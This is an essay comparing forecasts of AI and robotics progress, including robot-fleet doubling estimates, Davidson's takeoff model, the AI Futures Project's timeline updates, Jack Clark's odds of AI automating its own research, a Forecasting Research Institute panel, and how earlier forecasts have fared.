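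Binder's calculation still holds as an estimate of what is physically possible despite these objections, which matter more for predicting what is likely. A comment posted with *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a Forethought podcast interview with Binder, makes the same distinction. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out, but he thinks competition between countries would make it very hard to stop.

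### From a million robots to a billion

Suppose the world has one million capable general-purpose robots and the number doubles every year. After five years there are 32 million, and after ten there are 1.024 billion. Reaching a billion would take five years if the number doubled every six months, as Waymo's fleet would under its plan for 2027, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. At one doubling a year, starting with 10,000 robots instead of a million adds almost seven years.

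Robots could affect employment long before there were a billion of them. About 100 million Americans have jobs they can't do from home. A robot working around the clock puts in more than four times a full-time employee's hours, so about 23 million robots could work as many hours as all of those people. If every robot were in the United States and worked as well as a person, the fleet would reach that size during the fifth year. But in the first two years it could replace less than a fifth of those hours, so most people in physical jobs would have some warning.

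The last doubling would be the hardest. In the tenth year, factories would have to make 512 million robots, more than five times the number of motor vehicles the world now produces in a year.

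## What forecasters expect and why they differ

Few dated forecasts extend as far as a billion robots. Most stop at AI that can do the mental work people now do. The best way to compare them is by the gap between automated AI research and AI that can do nearly all remote work. A gap of a few months would make most office jobs automatable almost at once, while a gap of twenty years would leave AI jagged for a generation after AI companies have automated their own work. Several well-known forecasts give a date for only one of these two milestones.

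### From a fifth of mental tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. His median estimate was 3.6 years, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. His median date for AI that could automate all of these tasks was 2045, assuming it arrived before 2100. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

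In Davidson's model, larger training runs let AI do more tasks, both in ordinary production and in research on chips and software. This makes the economy richer and AI more efficient, which allows still larger runs. The model includes the feedback loop of step 2, but it doesn't depend on skill at AI research carrying over to other fields, because larger runs bring the remaining tasks within reach. It measures what AI could do rather than what employers use it for, so it leaves out most of step 4.

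The 3.6 years start at 20% of tasks rather than at automated AI research. If AI takes over AI research during that period, the gap from then on would be shorter than 3.6 years.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts and revises them often. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding and reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. The forecasters considered that the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

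By April 2026, timelines were getting shorter instead. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives median dates for the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. By this they roughly mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If the chance is near 65%, both milestones will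 probably arrive in 2027, less than a year apart.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled was the main reason for the change. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

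This forecast depends mostly on steps 1 and 2, and not at all on step 4, because its milestones concern ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to step 3. In the model, the move from superhuman research to all expert work is one more milestone of AI research, so any sign of faster research brings both dates closer. But METR measured only AI research. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come after AI research becomes superhuman, for example because data from other fields are hard to collect, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

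Tadepalli also thinks the forecasters credit AI with too much of the acceleration. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that the latest AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as productive and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, and the comparison leaves out its contribution. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

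### Changing one assumption at a time

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's August forecast, contains a model simple enough to rerun by hand. It assumes that AI's speed-up of coding, minus one, grows exponentially. If AI now makes coding *u* times as fast, *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, then

months to an automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

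Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for *u*, 5 months for *d* and 20 for *U*. Changing one at a time gives these dates, counted from August 2026.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| *u* − 1 doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs a 32-fold speed-up, as in the full model | September 2028 |
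| AI now makes coding only 1.04 times as fast, roughly his lower bound | April 2030 |

The level required for an automated coder changes the forecast by only four months, but uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today changes it by almost two years.

Forecasts based on time horizons can be much more sensitive to a single assumption. In an earlier version of the full model, one number determined whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this number could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters now give coding speed-ups the most weight, partly because people disagree so much about this number. METR's alternative model has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33. Its date of about 2032 is for the automation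 of AI research, so it covers only the start of the gap.

Forecasts of when AI will beat top experts at virtually everything depend partly on how fast its research judgement is assumed to improve. *AI Takeoff*, by the forum writer ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research judgement into two skills. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a full-size model, which a company can check by training one. The other is knowing whether a better score means a more valuable model, which is much harder to check. The adapted model's forecast is June 2027 if both skills improve at the rate in the original model, and February 2029 if the second improves a sixth as fast.

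The slower rate is ronbodkin's guess, inspired partly by Reed's argument that most fields require data from real use. Still, one assumption about hard-to-check work adds 20 months, which is more than the whole gap that the AI Futures Project's bolder forecasters expect.

Some of the project's forecasts of the gap were also adjusted by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead made a quarter of his simulations take at least six months to get from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts, to allow for obstacles that the model might leave out. He also capped many of the longest transitions at two, five or ten years, because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI will speed up chip production.

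### Clark's 60%

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives at least a 60% chance in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he puts the chance at 30% by 2027. These probabilities cover only AI research, so they do not imply any particular gap between automating AI research and automating other work.

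Clark supports step 1 with the same argument as Anthropic, that AI research is mostly engineering and rarely needs a radical new idea. He cites benchmarks on which AI has improved quickly, though not always to a high level. On SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. AI did less well at adapting small language models to particular tests. Its versions scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for those made by AI companies' staff.

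Clark's milestone may be easier to reach than that of a superhuman AI researcher. A system that builds its successor slowly, without any new ideas, could meet Clark's milestone but would fall well short of the world's best researchers. On step 2, he accepts that uncreative AI would improve itself more slowly. He expects large productivity gains wherever people use AI, but he also expects delays where digital work meets the physical world, as in drug trials. Someone could therefore share his forecast for 2028 and still expect a long gap.

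Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is slightly more cautious than the AI Futures Project about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. He puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He expects AI that does everything else to follow soon after, because a company could use the AI researcher to build it.

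### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The institute asked when a commercially available AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, the system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

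The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast and drop the assumption, the chance of such AI by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

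The institute polled the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before METR's findings at Anthropic and before GPT-6 Astra. Some of its shorter-term forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at 50% success is about a working week. If its horizon at 80% success is a fifth as long, AI can already do what the panel forecast for those years.

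This survey gives no date for automated AI research, so it provides no estimate of the gap. Its dates are compatible with several views of the four steps. A panel member might reject step 1 or step 2 and expect AI research to remain partly human for decades, or reject step 3 and expect companies to automate AI research soon but make slow progress elsewhere. The requirements for cost and commercial availability cover a little of step 4, but the forecast could come true without any employer using the system.

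### Epoch AI's reversed order

Epoch AI argues that broad automation will come before fully automated research, which implies a gap of zero or less. The argument does not depend on a particular date. If it is right, step 1 has the order wrong and step 3 matters little, because AI could already do most other jobs by the time it could transfer its research skill to them.

On this account, timelines could still be long even if AI is excellent at coding, since evidence like Clark's would show only that AI has mastered part of research. The MIT projection for 2030 is also gradual, but because it extends past success rates without assuming that automated research will change the trend.

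### Where the largest differences come from

| Forecast | AI research automated | AI can do nearly all mental or remote work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Not the starting point | Median 2045, if before 2100 | Not stated (3.6 years from 20% of tasks) |
| *AI 2027* | 2027 | 2027 | Months |
| Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Not stated, but under a year for the boldest |
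| Clark | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Not part of the 60% forecast | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not part of this survey | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Not stated |
| Epoch AI's argument | After most ordinary work | No date needed | Zero or negative |

The AI Futures Project's dates are about two decades earlier than the panel's, and different definitions do not explain the gap. The project's milestone requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, which is harder than the panel's milestone of beating a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks. The panel's conditions on cost and availability might add a few years, but hardly twenty.

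The autumn's evidence probably explains only a little more of the difference. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027. If the panel moved its dates by a similar amount, its medians would still be in the 2040s. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from disagreement about how much automated research speeds up progress (step 2) and whether that progress reaches fields where results are hard to check (step 3).

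The panel and Clark could both be right. Suppose AI research no longer required people at the end of 2028, and the panel's milestone arrived in 2050, more than twenty years later. Step 1 would then hold, but the sudden-jump argument would still fail.

These forecasts are less useful for estimating a second gap, between AI that can do nearly all remote work and machines that can do nearly all work, because those by Davidson, Lifland and colleagues, and the institute all cover mental or non-physical work. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect very capable systems soon but think they will take a long time to change the world. She proposes asking them how many years of ordinary progress in batteries, materials and robotics would happen each calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' mental work. An answer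 of two would suggest that physical change would take decades, while an answer of fifty would suggest something much closer to Binder's industrial explosion.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most of the first two years covered by *AI 2027*, 2025 and 2026, can now be compared with its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the scenario's descriptions of events were on schedule. By August 2026 their group put the pace at 70 to 90%. It also acknowledged that some predictions had been wrong. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and a survey showed no growth in public attention to AI.

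The scenario's forecasters did this grading themselves. Their 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's effect on the speed of research matters most here, and the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as predicted. The forecasters had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which made actual progress look further behind.

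Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, so the prediction that had looked worst now looked too cautious. But if Tadepalli is right about how little of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, the effect may still be behind the scenario. Either way, the scenario's record so far does not test step 3, because its jump to superintelligence comes in 2027.

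A slower pace would also lengthen the jump. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, even before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark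 by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

This record is a reason to discount the panel's late dates, but it mainly covers mathematics, programming and company revenue, where AI has done best. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics may not be underestimating it in teaching or courtroom work. Todd also notes that most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

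Forecasters have also changed direction together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), only one of the forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did. Patel had expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as a person, but Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If forecasters were using all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they had been adjusting too slowly.
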